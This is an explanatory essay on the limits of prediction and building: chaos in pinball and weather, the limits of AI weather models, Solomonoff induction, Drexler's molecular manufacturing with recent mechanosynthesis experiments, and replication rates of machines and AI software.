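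Even approximate solutions can be hard to compute. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to satisfy more than seven eighths of the clauses, by any fixed margin, in every 3-SAT formula that can be fully satisfied. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a much broader result, a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture in OpenAI's October release. The proof implies that, for many optimisation problems, guaranteeing even a slightly better approximation than a standard method does is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. One such problem is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. This limit also concerns the worst case, and on many actual networks the method gets much closer to the maximum.

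Worst-case hardness is therefore a poor guide to what a planning or design program can achieve, unless somebody chooses the inputs to defeat it. Cryptographers try to defeat code-breaking programs in this way. Users pick their keys at random, so a cipher must be hard to break for almost every key. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that such a cipher exists, since a problem can be very hard on a few inputs and easy on nearly all others.

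## Limits on predicting the physical world

Even a computer that could solve every planning problem instantly would depend on its knowledge of the world. In many physical systems, a tiny error in that knowledge soon grows until the prediction is useless. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue in AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this limits any intelligence, since no measurement is perfect.

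### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is chaotic if small errors in its state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is the time in which such an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. An error of size d grows to size D in about

Lyapunov time × ln(D/d).

If the Lyapunov time is one day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by 6.9 days. Another 6.9 days requires another thousandfold improvement.

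Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, analyses a simplified pinball table where a ball moves without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps L between disks are 5 centimetres. Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. The paths hit a disk at points where its surface directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so when the ball reaches the next disk, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is five times the original distance.

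The Lyapunov time here is about 0.6 bounces. Once the error reaches 2 centimetres, nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 centimetres |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| The width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 22 |

Heninger stops at 12 bounces because he takes the width of an atom as the best precision quantum mechanics allows. That limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the uncertainty in an object's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum is at least ħ/2. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the position can be known to within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres before the uncertainty in velocity becomes the larger problem. Ten million times more precision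 adds only ten bounces, which take half a second, and the vibration of the atoms in the disks would probably spoil the forecast before then.

A full quantum simulation would not help either. Heninger explains that the ball's wave function starts as a narrow packet whose centre follows the ordinary path and whose width grows at the same rate as the error. After enough bounces, the wave function covers the whole table, so even unlimited computation would give only the exact odds of finding the ball in each place.

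### Why weather forecasts may have a fixed horizon

In pinball, better measurement always lets us predict somewhat further ahead, but this may not be true of the atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a limit to how far ahead some fluids can be predicted, and that no improvement in measurement short of perfection can extend it. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, calls this the real butterfly effect and distinguishes it from the simpler chaos of Lorenz's well-known 1963 equations.

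The reason is that errors grow faster at smaller scales. Errors in the position of a large storm system double in about three days, those in a single cloud double sooner, and those in the eddies inside the cloud sooner still. Suppose a weather model with perfect observations can forecast seven days ahead, and that its only fault is that it ignores everything smaller than its grid. Halving the grid spacing removes some of the error, but the errors that remain are at a smaller scale and grow twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter, and so on:

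7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

This argument is simplified. In *Butterfly effects* (2024), a reply to critics, Palmer accepts that nobody has rigorously proved or disproved that the horizon exists. The question is related to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent OpenAI proof that solutions of these equations can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof does not settle how fast small errors spread in the atmosphere.

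The best evidence for the horizon comes from simulations. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), ran a conventional physics-based weather model from slightly different starting states, with differences ranging from the size of today's measurement errors down to a thousandth of that. Reducing the errors to a tenth extended the forecasts steadily. Below that the gains shrank, and the forecasts levelled off at 12 to 13 days by the team's chosen standard of accuracy. Other physics-based studies have found somewhat longer limits, such as 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

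### Vonich and Hakim's 30-day forecasts

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast learned from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it makes longer forecasts by feeding its output back in. Vonich and Hakim looked for starting states that would make its forecasts match what actually happened:

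1. Run a forecast from the best available estimate of the atmosphere on a past date.
2. Compare every step of the forecast with the weather that followed.
3. Calculate how each number in the starting state affected the error, and adjust them all slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat, gradually extending the forecast from two days to 14 or 32.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. After ten days, the average error was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and the smallest reduction was 77%. In a set of 61 cases fitted to 32 days of weather, a 15-day forecast was about as accurate as an ordinary five-day one. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and were slightly better than chance until day 33.

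The method requires knowing the outcome in advance, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. When Vonich and Hakim averaged all their corrections and applied the same average to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2%. This suggests that nearly all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, which they could find only by looking at the following weeks.

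The forecasts fitted to 14 days of weather stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30, although the fitting used no data from after day 14. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because fitting a forecast to the weather up to day 14 is much like starting a new one on that day, and day 30 is only 16 days later, which is close to the usual limit.

Another problem is that the adjustments may have corrected faults in GraphCast instead of errors in the starting state. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving their adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model. After four days, Pangu-Weather's error was 21% lower than usual, compared with 62% lower for GraphCast. They still concluded that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are probably predictable for longer than most meteorologists believe, because the forecasts had matched real weather rather than another run of the same model.

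Their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), weakened that conclusion. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself for each date. Corrections with about 90,000 parameters, 0.25% as many as the model has, also reduced the ten-day error by 86%. If changing the model works as well as changing the starting state, the improvement cannot show that errors in the starting state had limited the forecasts.

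They then accepted changes to the starting state only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The gain that GraphCast got from the starting state alone dropped from 79% to 31%, which suggests that much of the original improvement was specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they cannot tell where real improvement ends and overfitting begins. (Overfitting means matching the details of known data in a way that does not carry over to new cases.)

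AI models may also be unsuitable for measuring the limit. Selz and Craig tested six of them and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, tiny errors grew so slowly that forecasts could apparently extend forever. In others, including GraphCast, errors grew faster at first, but only because of numerical noise. Some of that noise disappeared on a different type of processor.

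In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trace the slow growth of errors in AI weather models to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested the idea on a set of equations with both slow and fast variables, where the true behaviour is known. An AI model trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast them well, but its errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system. Slow error growth in an AI model is therefore poor evidence that the atmosphere is so predictable.

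Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions that predict one, three, six or 24 hours at a time, showed a similar pattern. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grew quickly, much as they do in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only two days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. An AI model can apparently learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without tracking the small motions, which improves its forecasts but makes it less useful for studying how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

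### The ideal learner and its mistakes

So far the laws of motion have been known, at least roughly. An agent that has to learn the laws from data faces a further limit. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to learn, now called Solomonoff induction. The data are a string of 0s and 1s, and the task is to predict each bit from the ones before it. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

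1. List every program that could produce a string of bits. Give a program that is n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that simpler explanations count for more. (A rule about how programs end keeps the total weight at 1 or less.)
2. Discard each program as soon as its output disagrees with the data.
3. Predict whichever next bit has more of the remaining weight behind it.

Suppose the data come from a program 1,000 bits long. Each time the predictor guesses wrong, it discards programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because the predictor never discards the true program. The predictor can therefore make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the data continue.

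If the source is partly random, the predictor gives a probability for each bit instead of a guess. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of a 1, added up over the whole string, have an expected total of at most

K × (ln 2)/2.

If K is 1,000, the total is at most 347, even for an endless string. The predictor's probabilities must therefore become very accurate in the long run, but the bound does not show how soon. The value of K depends somewhat on the programming language.

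No machine can carry out the full method. Some programs run forever without producing the next bit, and because the halting problem is unsolvable, no general procedure can identify them. A real computer can approximate the weights by running more programs for longer, but it cannot compute how close the approximation is.

Chaos limits even the ideal predictor. In Heninger's game, predicting each extra bounce requires knowing the starting position five times more precisely, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, more bits of information. Twelve bounces take about 28 bits. If those bits are not in the data and cannot be deduced from them, the predictor can only give probabilities.

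### How much data a learner needs

In practice, the amount of data needed depends heavily on the method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate applies only to the method of searching the records for a day almost identical to today and seeing what happened next. Modern AI models need about 40 years of data. They ignore small-scale detail, learn a general rule for how weather changes instead of looking for a match, and apply what they learn in one region to similar events elsewhere.

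Slow processes are harder to work around. Following 10,000 patients for one year does not show how many will be alive after five. Engineers can make chips age faster by heating them, but they then need a reliable theory of how heat affects ageing. A climate pattern that takes 20 years to repeat appears only twice in a 40-year record, and observing a third cycle takes another 20 years, however fast the computers are.

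Simulated data can partly make up for a short real record. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes an AI model trained on over 10,000 years of weather generated by another AI model. After some adaptation to real conditions, its forecasts for the coming weeks were about as good as those of a leading European forecasting centre, and they improved with more simulated data. But the simulated years can contain only patterns that follow from what the first model learned, so if the real record is too short to reveal a slow process, simulating more years will not reliably reveal it either.

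### Does unpredictability limit the value of intelligence?

Monica Anderson, in 2010, and Neil Lawrence, in 2016, argued that limits on prediction put a ceiling on intelligence. Kaj Sotala summarises their case in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* An agent that plans further ahead has to consider exponentially more possibilities, while noise makes its model of the world less and less reliable. If each step has ten possible outcomes, a six-step plan has a million possible sequences and a 12-step plan has a trillion. On this argument, extra intelligence would bring little benefit past some point.

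Sotala replies that limits on prediction do not show that humans are anywhere near them, or that a machine would take long to get from below human ability to well above it. A LessWrong post, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, adds that if success required long-range prediction and chaos prevented it, humans would not be able to achieve much either.

Both replies are right about the general argument, but the room for improvement can still be small in a particular field. The best AI weather models, for example, make useful forecasts up to nine or ten days ahead. If the limit of predictability is about two weeks, that range can grow only by a factor of about 1.5. This reasoning does not apply to mathematics, where nothing corresponds to measurement error.

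In other fields, people may predict badly because they get too little feedback. Sotala cites a survey by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform poorly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. A parole officer may wait years to learn this, and never learns what would have happened after the opposite decision. A machine with access to thousands of officers' records might do much better without being any more intelligent, though it would still have to wait for the outcomes.

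### Steering instead of forecasting

An agent often does not need a precise forecast. AI Impacts notes that the statistics of a chaotic motion may be predictable even when its details are not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but it will very probably be warmer than in January. Odds can also be enough to act on. Forecasters estimate the odds of a storm by running a weather model about 50 times from slightly different starting states and counting how many runs produce one. Palmer reports that disaster relief agencies now send food and medicine ahead of an extreme event when its probability passes a threshold they set in advance.

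Another option is to avoid the unpredictable parts of a system. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with a flipper instead of trying to calculate a long series of bounces. They then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually works this way, and that it is foolish to get into situations that require genius for an ordinary result. The players do get high scores, so the 12-bounce limit is a poor measure of how well someone can play.

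An agent can also correct errors as they arise. Suppose a machine could nudge the ball between the disks after every bounce to keep it within a centimetre of a chosen path. An error grows about fivefold per bounce, so the machine would have to measure and correct the ball's position to within 2 millimetres each time. With equally good control of the ball's direction, it could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely. Without corrections, even an initial measurement accurate to the width of an atom would keep the ball close to the path for only about 12 bounces.

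This works only if the agent can observe and act before the errors become too large, and if it has enough force to correct them. Both conditions are easy to meet with a small steel ball and very hard to meet with the atmosphere. According to Selz and Craig, tiny disturbances can completely change the pattern of clouds in a stormy region within 6 to 12 hours. An agent trying to steer the weather by small nudges would have to measure the air over a huge area and act on it several times a day. Other agents can also be hard to steer, because a rival company or army may change its plans as soon as it notices the attempt.

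## What limits machines that build with atoms

A pinball player has to correct an error before it grows. A machine that assembles things from atoms faces new errors all the time, because heat keeps every part of it shaking. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed such machines in the 1980s, and scientists have argued ever since about whether they could work. Much of the argument concerns how familiar physics changes at a scale of nanometres. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or about six carbon–carbon bonds laid end to end.)

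### What changes with size

Suppose we make every part of a machine a thousand times smaller in each dimension but keep the stress (force per unit area) the same. The forces become a million times weaker, because the areas shrink by that factor, while the masses become a billion times smaller. Each part can therefore accelerate a thousand times faster. It has a thousandth of the distance to cover, so it reaches the same top speed and completes a cycle in a thousandth of the time. *What can we learn from scaling* uses this rule to explain why flies are hard to hit. An arm 100 nanometres long whose tip moves at one metre per second can cover its own length in a ten-millionth of a second.

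Power per unit of volume also rises as machines shrink. *Scaling of Classical Mechanical Systems* compares a car's gearbox, which transmits about four million watts per cubic metre, with a one-nanometre cube that exerts a billionth of a newton at one metre per second. The cube transmits 10¹⁸ watts per cubic metre. A cubic millimetre packed with such cubes would handle a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces. It would burn up if even a millionth of that turned into heat, so real machines would have to run at much lower power.

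Thermal motion and drag work against small machines. The thermal energy kT is the same for a part of any size, but the energy of a part's driven motion shrinks with its mass. At 300 kelvin, a loose diamond cube ten micrometres wide jiggles at about 0.06 millimetres per second. A cube ten nanometres wide jiggles at nearly two metres per second, which is faster than the tip of the arm above. In water, drag stops small objects almost at once. A diamond ball 20 nanometres across, starting at one metre per second, coasts less than a tenth of a nanometre.

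Surfaces also matter more at small scales. Making a cube a thousand times narrower divides its surface area by a million but its weight by a billion, so stickiness and friction become more important relative to weight. In a cube with ten atoms along each edge, nearly half of the atoms are on the surface. Ghosh's *Scaling Laws* points out that shifts like these make small systems behave in unexpected ways well before they are small enough to require quantum mechanics.

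The usual scaling rule for wear can mislead at the nanometre scale because it assumes that surfaces wear away smoothly. By that rule, a part that lasts a year in a machine a metre wide would last only 30 milliseconds in a machine a nanometre wide. But at this scale an atom either stays in place or breaks off, and a strong enough bond can keep it in place for a very long time.

### How far a springy arm strays

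Every arm bends a little under a force, and for a nanoscale arm the random pushes of heat are enough to matter. Treat the arm as a spring with stiffness s, in newtons per metre. Moving its tip sideways by a distance x takes an energy of ½sx². At temperature T, the chance of finding the tip at x is proportional to e^(−sx²/2kT), which is a bell curve with

variance = kT/s.

At 300 kelvin, thermal motion gives a part held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre a positional variance of 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres, or a standard deviation of 0.02 nanometres. A carbon-carbon bond in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, between seven and eight times that standard deviation. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* uses the same formula and predicts that rigid machines in a vacuum will hold reactive molecules in place to within about 0.1 nanometres.

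How often the tip strays too far depends very strongly on its stiffness. If the nearest wrong atom is one bond length from the right one, a tip that strays by more than half that distance could react with it. For a tip with sideways stiffness s at temperature T, the chance of straying by more than a distance r in any sideways direction is e^(−sr²/2kT).

| Stiffness at the tip (newtons per metre) | Standard deviation (nanometres) | Chance of straying more than half a bond length at 300 kelvin |
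|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 0.033 | 1 in 15 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 40 | 0.010 | 1 in 2.7 trillion |

The first row is for an arm of stiffness 10 holding a molecule of stiffness 6, which is Drexler's estimate for one design of a tool that pulls off hydrogen atoms. The arm and the molecule bend like two springs joined end to end, so together they are softer than either one alone. A stiffer arm could never bring the total above 6 unless a chemist also braced the molecule.

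Cooling from 300 to 4 kelvin makes the error almost nine times smaller, according to the formula. But quantum uncertainty leaves even a perfectly cold atom's position uncertain, by about 0.011 nanometres for a single carbon atom held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre. Designers can choose the stiffness, the temperature and the distance between reactive sites, but they can't eliminate thermal or quantum noise.

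### Drexler's molecular manufacturing

Drexler (1991), in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, and then in the book *Nanosystems* (1992), worked out how a factory of such machines might operate. It would rely on mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by placing atoms or molecules mechanically. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a liquid until they happen to collide in the right way. In Drexler's factory, machinery would bring them together:

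1. Selective pumps take in simple feedstock molecules and pass them into a vacuum, where there is nothing else for them to react with.
2. Belts and rollers turn the molecules into reactive fragments and press them onto growing parts. Stiff arms do the less repetitive work.
3. Larger machines join the parts into blocks, and still larger ones join the blocks, until the product is big enough to see.

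The parts would be made of "diamondoid", stiff solids similar to diamond. One of Drexler's arm designs is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, with about four million atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports his calculation that such an arm might make as few as one error in 10¹⁵ operations at room temperature. The book also describes a much cruder device that Drexler proposed as a starting point. It has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, performs 200 operations a second and can tolerate one error in 10⁸. At that error rate, if each operation places one atom, about four in five objects of the device's own size would be flawless.

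Drexler estimated that a whole factory weighing one kilogram could make about a kilogram of product an hour. Freitas and Merkle classify it as a factory of specialised devices, none of which could copy itself alone. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculates that even at a million atoms per second, one device would need more than a billion years to build a gram. A kilogram of carbon has 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so making one in an hour at that speed takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ devices. With their supports, that many of Drexler's arms would weigh only about two grams. The estimate of output is therefore consistent with the size of the arms, but it assumes that they work a million times a second and that all of them have already been built.

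Energy does not appear to be a major limit. In their assembler design, Freitas and Merkle assume that making each bond wastes as much energy as breaking it would take. Adding a carbon atom then takes about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and a kilogram of carbon takes about 15 kilowatt-hours, close to what a smelter uses to produce a kilogram of aluminium. Drexler expected less waste, because a machine that guides a reaction gradually can recover part of the energy it releases.

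All these figures are calculated for machines that nobody has built. *Nanosystems* has chapters on positional error, radiation damage, friction and possible routes to building such machines, so Drexler considered the obvious difficulties. Experiments are needed to check whether he estimated them correctly.

### What scanning probes have built

The main tool for such experiments is the scanning tunnelling microscope. It holds a sharp tip less than a nanometre from a surface and measures a tiny electric current across the gap. This measurement is sensitive enough to show single atoms. In 1989 researchers at IBM used one to push 35 xenon atoms into the shape of the company's initials. The atoms only rested on the metal surface, so the researchers had arranged them without forming bonds.

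Chemists later used probes to make and break strong bonds. Chemistry World describes a carbon wire with up to eight triple bonds. *Handmade Nanoarchitectures* explains how a probe can activate molecules on a salt surface, push them together and join them. These reactions relied on voltage pulses rather than force and position alone. In 2003 a group in Osaka used force alone, pressing with a probe to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back. But according to a project summary from the US Department of Energy, mechanosynthesis had made only flat structures up to that time.

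CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since gone further. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, turned the usual arrangement upside down. Ordinary tips are a problem because nobody knows exactly how their atoms are arranged. The CBN team instead makes the probe the building site and uses molecules of known structure as the tips:

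1. They heat a silicon pyramid to 1,200 °C, which leaves a clean, flat terrace at its top, tens of nanometres across.
2. They scatter three-legged molecules over a second silicon surface facing the pyramid. As the pyramid moves over it, each upright molecule produces an image of the terrace.
3. With a higher voltage, they knock an iodine atom off the head of one molecule, exposing a very reactive pair of carbon atoms.
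4. They line this pair up with a chosen spot on the terrace, switch the voltage off and bring the two surfaces together. If nothing happens, they repeat the approach 0.05 nanometres closer.

In the first experiment, the molecule pulled a single hydrogen atom off the silicon. At a distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts prevents this. That is over 3,000 times the thermal energy at the experiment's temperature of 4.4 kelvin. Moving the surfaces closer removes the barrier, so whether the reaction happens depends only on their position.

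The next step was to add atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used voltage pulses to strip two hydrogen atoms from a flat, hydrogen-covered area of silicon, then pressed a carbon pair onto the gap. They placed nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in an X. They also placed one pair on top of another, making a four-carbon chain that no one had reported before. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on bare silicon and also removed silicon atoms, up to about ten in one pattern.

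| Operation | Temperature (kelvin) | Successes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4.4 | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 4 | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 4 | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 4 | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
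| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned molecule | 4 | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| The same | 77 | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

These results are impressive for reactions between single molecules and chosen atoms, but they are far from what a factory would need. The chance of completing all four of Cowie's steps without a mistake is about 70%. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%, while Drexler's crude starting device needs a rate of one in 10⁸. Demonstrating that rate would take some 300 million flawless trials. Repair can close part of the gap. In one case, Blue and colleagues used another molecule to remove a silicon atom that had come loose and stayed on the surface.

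Speed is further behind. Cowie and colleagues do not report a speed, but they take an image after every small step of the approach, and a microscope of this kind usually needs minutes per image. Even at one carbon pair a minute, placing 20 million atoms would take 19 years. Automation should help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can move individual molecules into place. A large increase in output would still require many probes working at once. All the CBN figures come from the company, which treats the data behind the silicon-removal results as intellectual property.

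### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of Drexler's proposal was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule C₆₀. He set out his objections in *Scientific American* in 2001 and debated them with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. He argued that a chemical reaction involves the two atoms that join and a dozen or so around them, and that a machine would need a finger for each of those atoms to control the reaction. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre wide. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off. Smalley regarded both problems as fundamental, so his objections are claims about physical law.

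Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his design, one arm brings one reactive molecule to a surface, and the rest of the molecule and the solid below keep the other atoms in place. The CBN experiments work this way, with a single molecule on one side and a crystal on the other. Smalley was right that many fingers would not fit, but a reaction can happen at the intended site without them, so the fat-finger problem does not rule out mechanosynthesis.

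Crowding is still a practical problem. Cowie and colleagues had their lowest success rate, 84%, when they tried to extend a carbon pair right beside a four-atom chain. They suggest that the incoming molecule sometimes bonded to that chain instead. Dense structures may therefore need slimmer tools or a different order of assembly.

Stickiness depends on the materials. When the CBN team pulls the surfaces apart, the weakest bond should break, so the carbon pair stays on the silicon only if its bond to the tool is weaker than its bond to the silicon. On bare silicon, the carbon sometimes bonded so strongly that it tore a silicon atom out of the surface, much as Smalley feared. Blue and colleagues used this effect to remove silicon atoms deliberately. They replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which holds it more firmly, and shortened the molecule's legs. The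 new molecule removed a silicon atom every time and never left carbon behind. Covering the silicon with hydrogen helped with placing carbon, because the surface then held its own atoms firmly enough for the carbon to come off the tool. Chemists have to solve the sticking problem separately for each kind of reaction, and nobody knows how many of the reactions in Drexler's design have a solution.

Smalley pointed out that a single device placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of a typical material. The arithmetic is right. It means that a useful factory would need an enormous number of devices, perhaps made by having them copy themselves, but it does not rule out such a factory.

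### What ribosomes prove

Both sides appealed to biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines about 20 to 30 nanometres across that read a strand of RNA and join amino acids in the order it specifies. A bacterial ribosome adds up to about 20 amino acids a second and gets roughly one in several thousand wrong. Drexler and his supporters cited ribosomes as proof that machines can follow a programme to build things molecule by molecule. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but replied that they work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make things like silicon crystals or steel.

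The ribosome shows that physics allows programmed molecular assembly, but it is little evidence about whether diamondoid factories could work, because it works so differently. It makes only one kind of link, the peptide bond, between building blocks that the cell has already prepared. Those blocks drift in by random motion instead of being carried on a rigid arm, and the ribosome holds on to the ones that match. The finished chain then folds by itself. The ribosome therefore doesn't show that a stiff machine could press highly reactive fragments together in a vacuum millions of times a second, or that a diamondoid part would keep its shape.

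Ribosomes make errors tens of thousands of times more often than Drexler's crude device, whose error rate is one in 10⁸. Cells still function because they make many copies of each protein and destroy many of the faulty ones. A factory that could test its parts and discard the faulty ones might likewise manage with less accurate tools than Drexler assumed, as long as the parts were small.

Artificial machines of this softer kind already exist. David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track and picks up three amino acids in order, though it takes hours to form each bond. DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into a planned shape, produces larger structures. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich attached a 25-nanometre arm to a DNA platform and turned it with electric fields within milliseconds. Such an arm can carry molecules and tiny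 particles to chosen places, but it is far too flexible to target individual atoms.

### Surfaces, Brownian motion and friction

Richard Jones, a British physicist who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), made a more detailed case against Drexler's design. He questioned whether rigid machinery suits conditions at the nanoscale, where living things have evolved other ways of working, but he did not argue that the design broke a law of physics.

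One objection about materials concerns their surfaces. An atom at the surface of a solid has fewer neighbours than one inside, so it often moves to form new bonds. Small parts are largely surface, so a gear that looks fine on a computer screen could rearrange itself into something else. The CBN experiments support this objection. When Blue and colleagues removed single silicon atoms from two neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind spontaneously formed a new pair in a different position, even at 4 kelvin. But on hydrogen-covered silicon, carbon pairs stayed where Cowie and colleagues had put them for days to weeks. Capping loose bonds can evidently keep some structures stable, but each new design needs checking.

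Jones's second doubt is about Brownian motion, the constant jostling caused by heat. Many biological motor proteins let this random motion carry them forward and use chemical energy to stop them slipping back. Drexler's machines have to resist it by being stiff. Physical law sets the amount of noise, but the damage it does depends on the design, and long, thin or loosely joined parts are the most vulnerable. The recent experiments hardly test this objection because they were done on cold surfaces. Positional variance is 75 times as large at 300 kelvin as at 4 kelvin, and many reactions that the cold prevents could happen by themselves in a warm machine.

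Friction is the objection with the least evidence for or against it. Nanomachines have a lot of sliding surface for their volume, and Jones expected them to lose much more energy than Drexler had calculated. But in 2004 a group in Leiden found that friction between a small flake and the graphite below it nearly disappears when their atoms do not line up. A flake that is free to turn can rotate back into line and stick, so a bearing would have to prevent that. Drag usually falls as parts move more slowly, so a factory that wasted too much energy could slow down and produce less. Nobody has built a working machine of diamondoid gears and bearings in which to measure the losses.

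He also asked how molecules would get in and out. The factory must let in feedstock but keep out water and oxygen. In ordinary air, gas molecules would cover a bare silicon surface within a few billionths of a second, and the CBN team works in a steel chamber at less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure. *Nanosystems* describes sorting devices that would pass only the right molecules, but engineers would again have to find a way to build a complete wall of them without a single leak.

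### The 2006 review and the choice of route

In 2001 the United States launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme that came to cost billions of dollars. Drexler later wrote in *Engines of Creation* that the programme had only seemed at first to be pursuing his vision. Congress asked the National Research Council to review the programme and consider whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The council's 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, accepted that theorists could calculate how molecular manufacturing systems might perform, but found that nobody could yet reliably predict their speeds, error rates, efficiencies or products in practice, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to real devices.

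The council neither endorsed the idea nor found it impossible, and that position still seems about right. The CBN results come from the kind of experiment the council wanted. They replace a few calculated error rates with measured ones, for a handful of reactions on cold silicon. They include no measurements of a nanoscale arm, bearing or factory, and Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

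Scanning probes may not be the best way to begin. Open Philanthropy distinguishes a "hard" route, in which microscopes place atoms one by one, from a "soft" route that starts with DNA and proteins. It lists Drexler and Jones among those who consider the soft route more promising. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (2015), Drexler suggested starting with machines that position ready-made molecular blocks instead of single atoms. Blocks can be large enough for a fairly flexible arm to place correctly, and chemists can make trillions of them in a flask. But no one has yet built the intermediate machines that would lead from the soft route's floppy machines in water to the stiff machines in a vacuum that Drexler's design ends with.

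## How fast machines can copy themselves

A replicator is a machine or organism that makes copies of itself from materials around it. Its doubling time, T, is the time a growing population of replicators takes to double, so one replicator becomes 2^(t/T) after a time t. A one-kilogram factory of the kind Drexler described would need about 10¹⁶ devices. If every device built another each hour, a single device would become that many after 54 hours.

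Software copies much faster than hardware. An AI model with a trillion one-byte parameters is a file of 8 × 10¹² bits, which a link carrying 400 billion bits per second transmits in 20 seconds. But the copy needs a computer to run it. According to *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, a server with eight current AI processors performs about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Carlsmith's middle estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the server can do enough arithmetic for 30 human-level copies. Adding more would slow down the others. Once all the computers are busy, running more copies at the same speed requires making the software more efficient or building more hardware.

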